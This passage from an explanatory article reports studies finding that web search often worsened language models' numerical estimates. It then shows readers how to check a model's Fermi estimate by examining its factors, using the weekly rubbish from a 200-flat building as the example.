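*TimeSeek* (2026), another forecasting study, also gives reason for caution about search counts. It found that search helped with questions about the economy and sport, but often made no difference or made forecasts worse on politics, science and technology.

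Hobor and colleagues gave four models web access for 25 questions from each of their datasets. Overall, search brought the estimate closer to the truth in only 39.8% of comparisons. It raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. GPT-5.2 seemed to improve, but there were too few questions to be sure.

Search helped least on the health survey, improving estimates in only 25% of comparisons. The result was nearly neutral, at 47%, for national health statistics, many of which are available online. Models looking for an unpublished figure may have found one for a different group or year and used it instead of a better guess. The experiment was small, and Hobor and colleagues did not test this explanation.

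### Checks a user can make

When a quantity is rarely written down, looking up the factors used to calculate it may be more useful than searching for the quantity itself. A user can ask the model to list its factors, with a range for each, and then check which ones have been published. This can reveal a mistake that can't be seen in the final number alone, such as using the figure for cement in place of the one for concrete.

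The next step is to measure the factor that contributes most to the uncertainty. Suppose the manager of a building with 200 flats wants to know how much rubbish the residents throw out each week. A model multiplies 200 by the number of kitchen bins each household fills each week (1 to 3) and the weight of a full bin (1 to 10 kg). The table shows how much each further check would help, assuming that the model's ranges are calibrated 90% ranges and that errors in different factors are independent.

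| What the manager checks | 90% range for the building |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 310 to 3,900 kg |
| Bins per household: exactly 2 | 400 to 4,000 kg |
| Weight of a full bin: 5 kg, to within 20% | 970 to 3,100 kg |

Counting the bins hardly narrows the range, but weighing some of them cuts the ratio of its upper bound to its lower bound to about a quarter. The factor to measure first is the one with the widest range on a log scale. If the model is overconfident about a factor, that factor's range may be too narrow, so factors with no printed figure deserve extra suspicion.

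The manager can then compare the result with a different kind of evidence. The audit in Victoria found that households threw out an average of 9.7 kg of garbage a week, which would come to 1,940 kg for 200 flats, well inside the last range. People in flats may throw out less than the households in the audit, but a total of 20,000 kg would clearly have been a mistake.
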